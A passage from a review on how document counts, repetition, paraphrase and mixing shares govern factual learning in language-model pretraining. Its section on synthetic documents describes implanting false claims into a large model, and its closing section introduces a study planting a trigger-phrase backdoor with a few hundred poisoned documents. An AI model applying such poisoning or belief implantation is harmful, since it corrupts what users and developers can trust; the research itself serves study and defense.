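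Merullo and colleagues found a similar exception in questions about which constellation a star belongs to. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these correctly after five examples, although the star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model does this.

### Removing the mentions

To test whether the mentions cause the learning, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. For questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus. Both models did about equally poorly on questions that had few.

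That is good evidence that the documents matter, but weaker evidence that their number is the right thing to count. Kandpal and colleagues cut each question's document count to zero and tested no intermediate counts. Deleting whole documents also removed everything else in them, which shrank the corpus by about 30% and made training 30% shorter. They compared accuracy only on the affected questions, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because a less capable model might do worse on those too.

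Later work removed less text at a time. In 2026, Nadkarni and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues retrained models after removing or anonymizing mentions of entities, and found that this suppressed the learning of facts about them. Elazar and colleagues (2023) had already shown a causal effect of co-occurrence on factual predictions, but Nadkarni and colleagues found that removing co-occurrences did not fully account for what models learned. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which reviews several of these studies, also cites a problem raised by Zhang and colleagues (2024), that models tend to learn which names go together instead of how they are related. A model that had learned only that Dante goes with Florence would give the right birthplace, but it would also say that he died there, when he actually died in Ravenna.

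In the cleanest removal experiment, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. In one version, they removed every sentence that contained both the subject and the answer for any of 500 facts, allowing for variant spellings, which was only 0.6% of the tokens. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that named the subject. As a control, they removed about as much text as in the stricter version but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

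Removing only the shared sentences did not eliminate the models' ability to identify the facts. A sentence about Einstein and relativity, for example, still suggests that his field was physics, even if it never uses the word. A model can therefore have evidence for a fact whose sentence count is zero. The count seems to be partly an indicator of how much related text there is, and two facts with the same count could have very different amounts of it.

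Total corpus size is a poor substitute for counting the documents that mention a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues first trained a model on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, in which only 601 of their 7,731 test facts had more than 10 co-occurrences. The model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly. They then switched to Wikipedia for the factual part of their study.

### Mentions in other languages

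A count that adds up all languages assumes that an Arabic page about a fact helps with an English question. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much it helps. They wrote 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictional company sells, and generated differently worded documents about each one in each language. Different groups of facts got 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents in one language and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in the two languages, with these documents mixed in, and fitted

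accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (documents in A) + β_B × (documents in B)

The ratio β_B / β_A is the value of a foreign document compared with a native one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 5.9%. At 0.9%, a fact with 1,000 English documents and 1,000 Arabic ones has a total count of 2,000, but for an English question it is worth about as much as 1,009 English documents. (The straight line is a rough fit, since accuracy rose more slowly at higher counts, but a different curve is unlikely to turn 1% into anything near 100%.)

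Evidence from natural facts looks more favorable to transfer between languages, but some of it may reflect guessing. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B recalled 209 facts in Arabic whose document counts fell below the best cutoff for that language, and they attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. However, the successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where guessing is easy. In the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, the models seemed to transfer far more knowledge from English when the wrong options were random than when they were close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. When the test used the harder options and all Persian sentences about the subject had been removed, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over. Facts about Iranian people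 and places, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred.

Some names have the same spelling in languages that share a script. Liu and colleagues' search therefore gave English and French the same count for the pair "France" and "Paris". The shared count may be partly harmless, because the model's tokens for these names are also the same in both languages. Liu and colleagues did find that languages in the Latin alphabet benefited across a wider range of relations.

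Gaber and colleagues tested the role of shared tokens by training on two copies of English with identical text processing but separate token numbers. The value of a document in the other copy was −2.6%, effectively zero, although the copies had the same grammar and words. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the value rose to 82.7%. For real Arabic, replacing each word with an English equivalent before training raised the value from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%, but even then it took about eight documents in one language to match one in the other.

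## Repeated text compared with varied wording

A document count is the same for 100 copies of one page as for 100 pages that state the same fact in different words. Training on the copies makes a model better at reciting the page, while training on the varied pages usually makes it better at answering questions about the fact. The advantage of varied pages for answering questions ranges from nothing to almost 90 percentage points across experiments.

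### Facts a model can recite but not use

The largest advantage comes from a study of invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, always in the same order. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

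With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly. Given the words before an attribute, they predicted its first token correctly over 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, and over half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model still scored close to zero after 1,350 passes through the biographies. With five biographies per person, in different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

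Much of this gain came from varying the sentence order rather than the wording. Five differently worded biographies in a fixed sentence order gave 41%, while the same six sentences shuffled into five different orders gave 70%. The shuffled biographies count as five copies if the unit is the exact sentence, but as five different texts if the unit is the exact document.

To find out why the order mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time at any point earlier than the word just before it. With five shuffled biographies per person, it succeeded almost every time as soon as the person's name had appeared. If the order is fixed, a model can learn that someone born on a certain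 day who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. This predicts the text perfectly but doesn't help the model answer a question that gives only the name.

A model can also learn to answer questions about people without seeing varied biographies of them. When the original training mixture included questions about half of the people, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even with only one biography per person. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. How well a model can use a fact therefore depends partly on texts about other facts, and a count of the texts that state the fact leaves these out.

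Later work with the same kind of biographies, such as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), treats varied text as necessary for learning facts. Developers have also acted on this idea. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot rephrased factual text up to twice for its Kimi K2 model so it could train on the same wording fewer times.

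### Why the reports conflicted

Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted fictional facts into pretraining and found that paraphrases made factual learning worse, but that models forgot duplicated facts faster. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tried to explain the disagreement. They continued training OLMo 2 models on recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, adding these documents to every batch for 100 steps and filling the rest of the batch with general text. One version used the original documents every time, while another cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases.

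With 64 sequences per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the originals improved for about 20 exposures. It then leveled off and got sharply worse because of overfitting, fitting the exact training text at the expense of everything else. With paraphrases, the model avoided this sharp decline and kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrases helped only models with 7 billion parameters or more, and slightly hurt performance at 1 billion.

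The advantage of paraphrases shrank as the batches grew. With 256 sequences per batch, the originals almost matched the paraphrases on questions that required an inference. On factual questions, the originals did better in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 1,024 sequences per batch, paraphrases gave no consistent gain on either kind of question.

Lee and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens per batch. Allen-Zhu and Li used 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 49,000 tokens. Larger batches mix more general text into each step, which also reduces overfitting and leaves less of it for paraphrases to prevent.

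This explanation is plausible, but batch size is probably not the real cause. Lee and colleagues added the same documents whatever the batch size, so those documents also made up a smaller share of the tokens in a larger batch. Allen-Zhu and Li's pretraining batches contained only biographies and no general text, so a larger batch would just have added more biographies. Their models also trained on each biography hundreds of times. Paraphrases seem to help when a model would otherwise overfit the exact wording, and a small batch is only one of the conditions that make such overfitting likely.

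### Different kinds of text about the same thing

Lee and colleagues also tested "auxiliary views", which explain the same material in another form. A language model rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers. Every version of the training used the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding these texts meant using the originals less often. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at 1,024 sequences per batch. The last column is the average log-probability of the correct phrase in factual statements, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

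| Training text | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct | Log-probability of the exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

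Training on auxiliary views alone raised accuracy on multiple-choice factual questions by 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for training on the originals, even though the questions came from sentences in the originals. But the originals did better on word-for-word completion, by about 2 nats, which means a typical exact phrase was about seven times as probable after training on the originals as after training on the auxiliary views.

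Leaked answers probably don't explain the advantage, since the auxiliary views contained the tested phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases did. The advantage was small or absent at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Counting distinct texts doesn't capture these effects, because it gives a textbook chapter and a light paraphrase the same weight. However, the experiment lasted only 100 steps, late in pretraining, and a check with human-written texts covered just two documents.

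### Drawing conclusions from a fact

Some tests require more than a reworded answer. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version of the training they repeated a single statement in two formats, and in the other they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and scenarios that showed a consequence.

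Every answer was graded by two standards. The strict standard required the right conclusion, while the lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. That answer meets the lenient standard but not the strict one, because it does not say that the container would melt. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores after training on the repeated statement, compared with 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

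Increasing the training on the repeated statement from 24 steps to 192 did not close the gap or consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which could have given them an unfair advantage. But when O'Neill and colleagues used only restatements and simple recall questions, the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. They trained on one example at a time, which makes overfitting to a single wording likely, so the benefit of varied wording might be smaller in a large pretraining batch.

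### Synthetic documents that implant false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used varied documents on a much larger scale. They wanted to make a model treat a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents averaging 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The model's answers typically began to follow the claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents.

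One experiment kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to write them. With the fewest prompts, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Variety made little difference when the model was asked about the claim directly, but a large difference on tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

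Another experiment kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of unique documents, so that each one appeared more often. For plausible claims, this did little harm. For one implausible claim, cutting the unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the share of the model's answers that followed the claim from 80% to 50%. Total exposures are therefore a reasonable unit for a plausible claim that testers ask about directly, but not for one that contradicts what the model has already learned.

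The documents' content also mattered. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, contradicted the intended story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had a language model revise them with different aims. Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them state it more directly, produced large improvements. Making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known ones made no difference, but replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. In a document count, a clumsy page that states a claim plainly therefore counts for more than a realistic page that only hints at it.

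### When different wordings act like copies

Whether two texts are different enough to count separately may depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 web documents, for instance by translating them or deleting 5% of their words, and compared each document's gradient with that of its altered version. Similar gradients mean that training on either version would move the model's weights in similar directions. In more capable models, the gradients of the two versions were consistently more alike than those of two unrelated documents. In weaker models, they often were not.

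Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for the number of independent documents that a dataset is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of different meanings they express (each equally common), and ρ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. For 100 rewordings of one statement, K is 1. The rewordings count as 100 independent documents if ρ is 0, about 9 if ρ is 0.1, and about 2 if ρ is 0.5.

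These figures describe how much new information the documents add to training as a whole, not how well the model learns the statement. If 100 rewordings all push the weights in the same direction, they are redundant for general ability, but that shared push may be what teaches the fact. Kazdan and colleagues also could not train models large enough to recognize translations as duplicates, so they used exact copies to test the effect on training. In Gaber and colleagues' models, documents in another language were still far from interchangeable with native ones.

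### What repetition costs the rest of the model

Heavy repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text it has never trained on. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents used once and 10% from a pool of repeated documents, so more repeats meant a smaller pool.

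The loss on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. Larger pools repeated less often did less harm, and smaller pools repeated more often generally did less harm too. The worst case in each set of runs raised the loss by 1% to 4.2%. Because loss falls slowly with more computing, the increase left the largest model only as good as one trained without repetition on about two-thirds of the computing power. Wasting 10% of the tokens would not by itself explain an effect that large.

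Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in linear regression, a much simpler model. Every training example has accidental features that don't hold in general. Across r independent examples, these features partly cancel out, and their combined variance grows in proportion to r. Across r copies of one example, the same features recur and don't cancel, so the variance grows with r². A tiny pool of repeated text does limited damage because the model can memorize it separately, and a large pool repeated a few times is almost as good as new text. A pool does the most damage when it is too big to memorize easily but is repeated often enough to distort what the model learns.

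The most harmful number of repeats was almost inversely proportional to model size. Extending the fitted curve to 7 billion parameters gives about 8 repeats. But above roughly 60 billion parameters, the curve gives less than one repeat, which is impossible, so it is a poor guide to models much larger than those tested.

Whether repeated tokens can replace new ones also depends on the subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, kept the token share of one kind of text constant while replacing new text with repeats. For mathematics, four passes through a quarter of the text gave nearly as low a loss on unseen mathematics as one pass through all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes raised the loss only slightly, but more than two raised it sharply. The share and the total number of tokens were the same in each comparison, so the difference can't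 be predicted from either.

A developer with a limited supply of good text must also decide how often to repeat it in place of ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. This number hardly changed with the amount of unique text, but it had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss the models reached in each domain. They attribute the correlation to low-loss text containing less unpredictable detail for the extra passes to fit. This is reasonable, but the correlation rests on only four domains, which differ in many other ways.

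In Li and colleagues' experiment, repeating mathematics hardly affected the loss on news or scientific papers. They made this comparison only for one, two and four passes, far below the numbers that did the most damage in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiment, so the two findings are compatible.

Good text repeated several times can also beat worse text used once. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes through a strictly filtered web dataset gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass through the ten-times-larger dataset it came from. This depended on raising the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero and limits overfitting. With the usual setting, a 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.489 after ten passes. Doubling the weight decay raised the score to 0.523, still below the 0.550 from a single pass through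 the same number of new filtered tokens.

Uneven repetition did more harm. When Fang and colleagues cut the filtered data down to a fixed budget, a sample that kept whole groups of duplicates scored 0.341, and a random sample with few duplicates scored 0.444. A sample with one copy of each document that originally had at least seven duplicates scored highest, at 0.458. People tend to copy good web pages more often, so the number of copies can help in choosing documents even when training on all the copies would be a mistake.

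Where the copies appear may also matter. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) measures how much a passage helps a model predict a related one that follows it. Adding exact repeats to the training data lowered this benefit by 0.81 nats, while adding restatements raised it by 0.80. The drop almost disappeared when the two copies were in separate windows of training text, perhaps because the model could no longer predict the second copy by copying the first.

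### Which count to use

The repetition count is the better unit for predicting word-for-word recall, with near-copies weighted by how many tokens they share with the original. Together with the size of the repeated pool, it is also the better unit for assessing damage to the rest of the model. The distinct-text count is better for predicting whether a model can answer reworded questions or draw conclusions from a fact, especially when the training mixture contains little other text. This count would be more useful if it gave more weight to texts that differ in structure and purpose than to light paraphrases.

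In the earlier example of the bridge that opened in 1931, the 1,000 documents were 20 copies each of 50 texts. The number of copies is the starting point for judging whether a model will recite one of those pages, while the number of distinct texts is the starting point for judging whether it can work out how old the bridge was in 1950. For the second question, it also matters whether the 50 texts are all rewrites of one press release or include different sources, such as a history of the town, an engineer's obituary and a ferry company's complaint about lost business.

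## What share of the training tokens it takes

Counts of copies, documents and distinct texts leave out the rest of the training data. Developers can't leave it out, because their computing budget limits the total number of tokens in a run, and every token from one source takes the place of a token from another. They therefore plan in shares. A source's mixing ratio then determines how many times training goes through it:

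passes = mixing ratio × total training tokens / tokens in the source

*UltraBERT* (2026) reports a training budget of 2 trillion tokens. A web dataset of 756 billion tokens made up 44.1% of that budget, which amounts to 1.17 passes through the dataset. A mathematics dataset of 21 billion tokens made up 2.9%, or 2.8 passes. The mathematics dataset had about a fifteenth of the web dataset's share, but training went through it more than twice as many times.

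A share also depends on which tokens one counts, because some training programs use certain tokens only as context and leave them out of the loss. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), one source supplied 25% of the sampled tokens but only 20.5% of the tokens that entered the loss.

When the total number of training tokens is fixed, shares can predict test scores well. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ranked web documents by how closely their word frequencies matched those of seven test sets. They trained models on 70 billion tokens each, drawn from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents, or from all of them. In one of the two web datasets, scores on the seven tests rose almost linearly as the match improved, while the average on four other tests showed no trend. But because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the number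 of relevant words rose with their share, and separating the effects of number and share would require varying the total.

### A threshold for learning anything

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) varied both the share and the total in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed educational web pages with invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, each giving five details about a person. Each time a biography came up in training, they shuffled its five sentences and picked one of five templates for each, so the wording varied. They then tested whether a model completed sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

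They first trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. When the biographies made up 20% of the tokens or less, the model scored 0.4%, the same as random guessing. It scored 7% at a share of 30%, 40% at a share of 40%, and 58% at a share of 45%. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% at a share of 40%.

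A larger share also means more exposures, but Gu and colleagues found that adding exposures through longer training did not have the same effect. When they kept the share at 20%, both models still scored close to zero after longer training. They trained the smaller model 16 times as long, for about 3,000 exposures per biography, and the larger one four times as long, for about 200.

In another set of runs with the 70-million-parameter model, the researchers adjusted the total so that every run made the same number of passes through the biographies.

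| Share of biographies | Total tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |

The number of exposures fails as a unit here, since the same number produced anything from no learning to nearly complete learning. The only planned difference between these runs was the amount of web text, which rose from about 3 billion tokens to 51 billion. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of biographies in each training step but leaves their share of the tokens unchanged, and it had little effect on the pattern.

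Gu and colleagues measured how long the smaller model took to reach 40% accuracy and fitted a power law to shares between 30% and 55%. Its exponent was 3.84, so halving the share multiplies the training needed by about 14. If a fixed number of exposures were enough, halving the share would only double it. The curve underestimated the training needed at lower shares. With a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as much training as the curve predicted.

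### Why a model might not store facts it has room for

The biographies would easily fit in the model. Given the number of possible dates, cities, universities, majors and employers, each person's details amount to about 46 bits, or 15 million bits for 320,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in other work that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for the smaller model.

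Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for this capacity. If the biographies have a mixing ratio of r, the loss that training tries to reduce is

total loss = r × (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

Suppose a fact comes up with frequency p in the biography data. Using one bit of capacity to store it lowers the loss on biographies by p, since the bit only helps when the fact comes up. If biographies make up a share r of the training tokens, the total loss falls by r × p.

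The same bit could instead improve predictions of web text. Gu and colleagues assume that a well-trained model of capacity M has a web loss of

web loss = C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants that depend on the text. The benefit of a little more capacity is the slope of this curve, αA / M^(α+1). In the total loss, that benefit counts 1 − r times. Storing the fact is therefore the better use of the capacity only if

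r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

The left side is the fact's frequency in the whole training mixture. When the biographies are a small part of the mixture, 1 − r is close to 1, which gives

threshold frequency ≈ αA / M^(α+1)

A larger model has a lower threshold because it already predicts the more common patterns in web text, so extra capacity improves its predictions there less. This explanation assumes that enough training moves the weights toward the lowest total loss that the model's capacity allows. Because all the biographies appear equally often, they should all cross the threshold at about the same point, which would explain the sudden rise in accuracy.

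To check the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different rates, with the whole set making up only 1% of the training tokens. For each model size, they recorded the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. They separately estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. The prediction implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts 19 times as rare, while the measured figure is 14 times. The agreement is fairly good for such a simple theory, but 1.152 is about as close to 1 as it is to 1.283, so a threshold inversely proportional to model size would fit almost as well.

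The constants A and α describe the web text, so the threshold for a fact depends on what else is in the mixture. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the argument to any number of sources. They assume that sources share common skills, such as basic grammar, but that each also has its own rarer skills, which compete for the model's remaining capacity. Changing the ratio of code to books can then affect the loss on a third source whose share of the mixture hasn't changed. Their formulas fitted measured losses better than earlier curves, with fewer adjustable constants.

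Forgetting might also explain the threshold. The rarer a fact is, the more unrelated training comes between its exposures, and below some frequency the model might forget what it learned from one exposure before the next. Chang and colleagues suggested a threshold of this kind in 2024, based on how quickly models forgot inserted facts. Both explanations imply that frequency matters more than the total number of exposures.

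### Share per fact

A dataset's share of the training tokens is a poor guide to whether a model will learn the facts in it. Gu and colleagues showed this by training the 410-million-parameter model on random subsets of the 1.28 million biographies while keeping the dataset's share at 20%, so that each remaining biography came up more often. The exposures in the table are estimates based on about 100 tokens per biography. The accuracy is for all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies were left out.

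| Biographies kept | Total tokens | Exposures per biography | Exposures per billion tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 billion | 50 | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 128 billion | 200 | 1.6 | near zero |
| 62.5% | 32 billion | 80 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 32 billion | 89 | 2.8 | 39.8% |
| 50% | 32 billion | 100 | 3.1 | 37.5% |
| 25% | 32 billion | 200 | 6.3 | 23.5% |

The model learned almost nothing with 62.5% of the biographies kept, but reached about 40% accuracy with 56.25%. Accuracy is lower in the last row only because 75% of the people were missing. The model had learned over 90% of the details about the rest.

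Most of these runs used the same total number of training tokens, so comparing them can't separate the effect of frequency from that of the number of exposures. In the second and last rows, each biography got about 200 exposures at a dataset share of 20%, but the biographies in the last row came up four times as often per billion tokens, and only the model in that row learned them. The quantity that predicts learning is therefore the share per fact, which is how often the training text states a particular fact relative to all the tokens trained on.

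This unit also predicts the result of the earlier experiment with the same model. At a dataset share of 40%, each of the 1.28 million biographies appeared 3.1 times per billion tokens, and the model scored 80%. With half as many biographies and half the share, the rate was still 3.1, and the model learned about 75% of the details in the biographies it trained on.

One result doesn't fit the capacity theory, though. Under the theory, a model that hasn't learned the biographies should have more capacity left for web text. With all 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, the web loss was only 0.001 higher than for a model trained on no biographies. With 62.5% of them, the loss was 0.021 higher, although the model still recalled almost none. With 56.25%, the model learned many of them, and the loss was 0.020 higher. The model trained on 62.5% may have stored something about the biographies that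 the test did not measure, but the theory doesn't predict that.

Dropping text also helped with real biographies. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people, and ten paraphrases of each. They then continued training a 410-million-parameter model, with this set making up 10% of the training tokens. Discarding the text about half of the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned.

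Adding compact entries that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation raised the share per fact without removing anyone from the dataset. Entries amounting to 10% of the original dataset's tokens roughly doubled how often each fact appeared, and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many. Some of this gain may come from the new format, since the earlier experiments on rewording found that varied text can help. But the result suggests that learning depends on how often a fact appears, not on how many tokens the surrounding documents take up. In the example of the bridge that opened in 1931, this favors counting the 20 tokens that give the date rather than the whole 500-token page.

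A skill that applies to many problems can be learned from a far smaller share of the tokens. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a mathematics dataset, where they made up less than 0.02% of its tokens. When the dataset made up half of the training mixture, the examples were about 0.01% of the mixture. The 70-million-parameter model trained on fewer than 3,500 different examples and solved 60% of new problems. Every example taught the same procedure, whereas the biographies' share was divided among more than a million separate facts.

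### Why small trial runs mispredict good mixtures

Developers usually choose mixing ratios by comparing several mixtures in small trial runs and extrapolating to the full run. But a ratio that works best in a short trial can be badly wrong for a long run. Developers also often have to revise the ratios when they add or clean a source. *Olmix* reduces the computing needed for these revisions by 74% because it updates only the affected parts of the mixture.

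In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) traced much of this error to repetition. They mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, with enough web text to avoid repeating any of the latter. They searched for the mixing ratio that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText articles at each of several training lengths. The table shows their results for a 1.17-billion-parameter model, with the number of passes over WikiText calculated from the ratios.

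| Total tokens | Best WikiText share | Passes through WikiText | Best share in trials with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

As training became longer, the best share of training tokens to take from WikiText fell from 100% to 15%, while the best number of passes through it rose only from 2 to about 5. A developer who used the shortest trial's 100% share in the full run would go through WikiText 32 times.

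The last column shows what happened when Zhou and colleagues shrank the dataset along with the training run. If the full run has T tokens, the dataset has n tokens and its ratio is h, a trial at one-sixteenth scale makes

(T/16 × h) / (n/16) = T × h / n

passes, the same as the full run. The shortest trial now pointed to a WikiText share of 5%. That is 10 percentage points from the best share for the full run, compared with 85 points when the dataset kept its original size.

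Matched repetition helps most when a developer can run only one short trial. When the ordinary method used trials at two lengths and fitted a straight line through the results, it was off by 9 points, about the same as matched repetition. With four lengths it was off by only about 1 point, but those trials together used 94% as many tokens as a full run. Matched repetition made predictions worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. That model's best result came from about 24 passes, so a sixteenth of WikiText did not give it enough different text to learn from. Zhou and colleagues chose the best mixture only by its loss on the small, high-quality sources, so a developer who also cares about other text might prefer a different one.

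Trials with smaller models can also mislead. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) gave a dataset of 100 million tokens an 80% share in every run and varied the number of passes. For mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model had a lower loss on unseen text after 16 passes than after 8. For a 520-million-parameter model, the loss was about 0.5 nats per token lower after 8 passes, which took half as much training. Because the share was constant, it could not have predicted this reversal. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that repetition harmed larger models sooner.

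### How far the threshold applies

No developer would devote 20% or 40% of its training tokens to invented biographies. According to Gu and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining data. A model can still learn some facts from a source with a small share, because the threshold applies to each fact. When biographies made up 1% of the tokens in total, models learned the most frequent ones.

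The uniform frequencies are a bigger limitation, because facts in real text differ in frequency and difficulty. As with the extraction of passages, sharp thresholds for individual facts could therefore produce a gradual rise in overall accuracy, like the one in the studies that counted documents. Gu and colleagues also tested existing models on questions about real entities, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular entities, and the relationship between model size and popularity roughly followed a power law within each model family. The fit was loose, so when they used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

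The theory also assumes that training lasts long enough for capacity to be the main limit, which is plausible for many current models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, compared with about 460 in the main runs of the 70-million-parameter model. The 410-million-parameter model had only about 80, so more training might have lowered its threshold. However, training it four times as long at a 20% share did not help.

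The lack of training might also explain why the results of the two main experiments don't match the measured exponent. The threshold fell about threefold, from roughly 9 exposures per billion tokens for the smaller model to 2.6 for one six times as large. An exponent of 1.152 would give nearly an eightfold drop.

These two slopes lead to very different predictions for a 7-billion-parameter model. Extrapolating from the 410-million-parameter model gives a threshold between 0.1 and 0.4 exposures per billion tokens, or about 600 to 2,400 exposures over the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. A run twice as long would need twice as many exposures, whereas the planted behavior in the poisoning experiments took a nearly constant number of examples.

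## A fixed number of examples or a fixed share

Two large experiments from 2025 inserted known texts into pretraining, and they disagree about whether a larger corpus requires more relevant documents.

### The same 250 documents in ever larger runs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, studies poisoned examples, which are training examples inserted to teach an unwanted behavior. In the main experiment, that behavior was producing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this at any point during pretraining, but they can measure many other behaviors only after fine-tuning.

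The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

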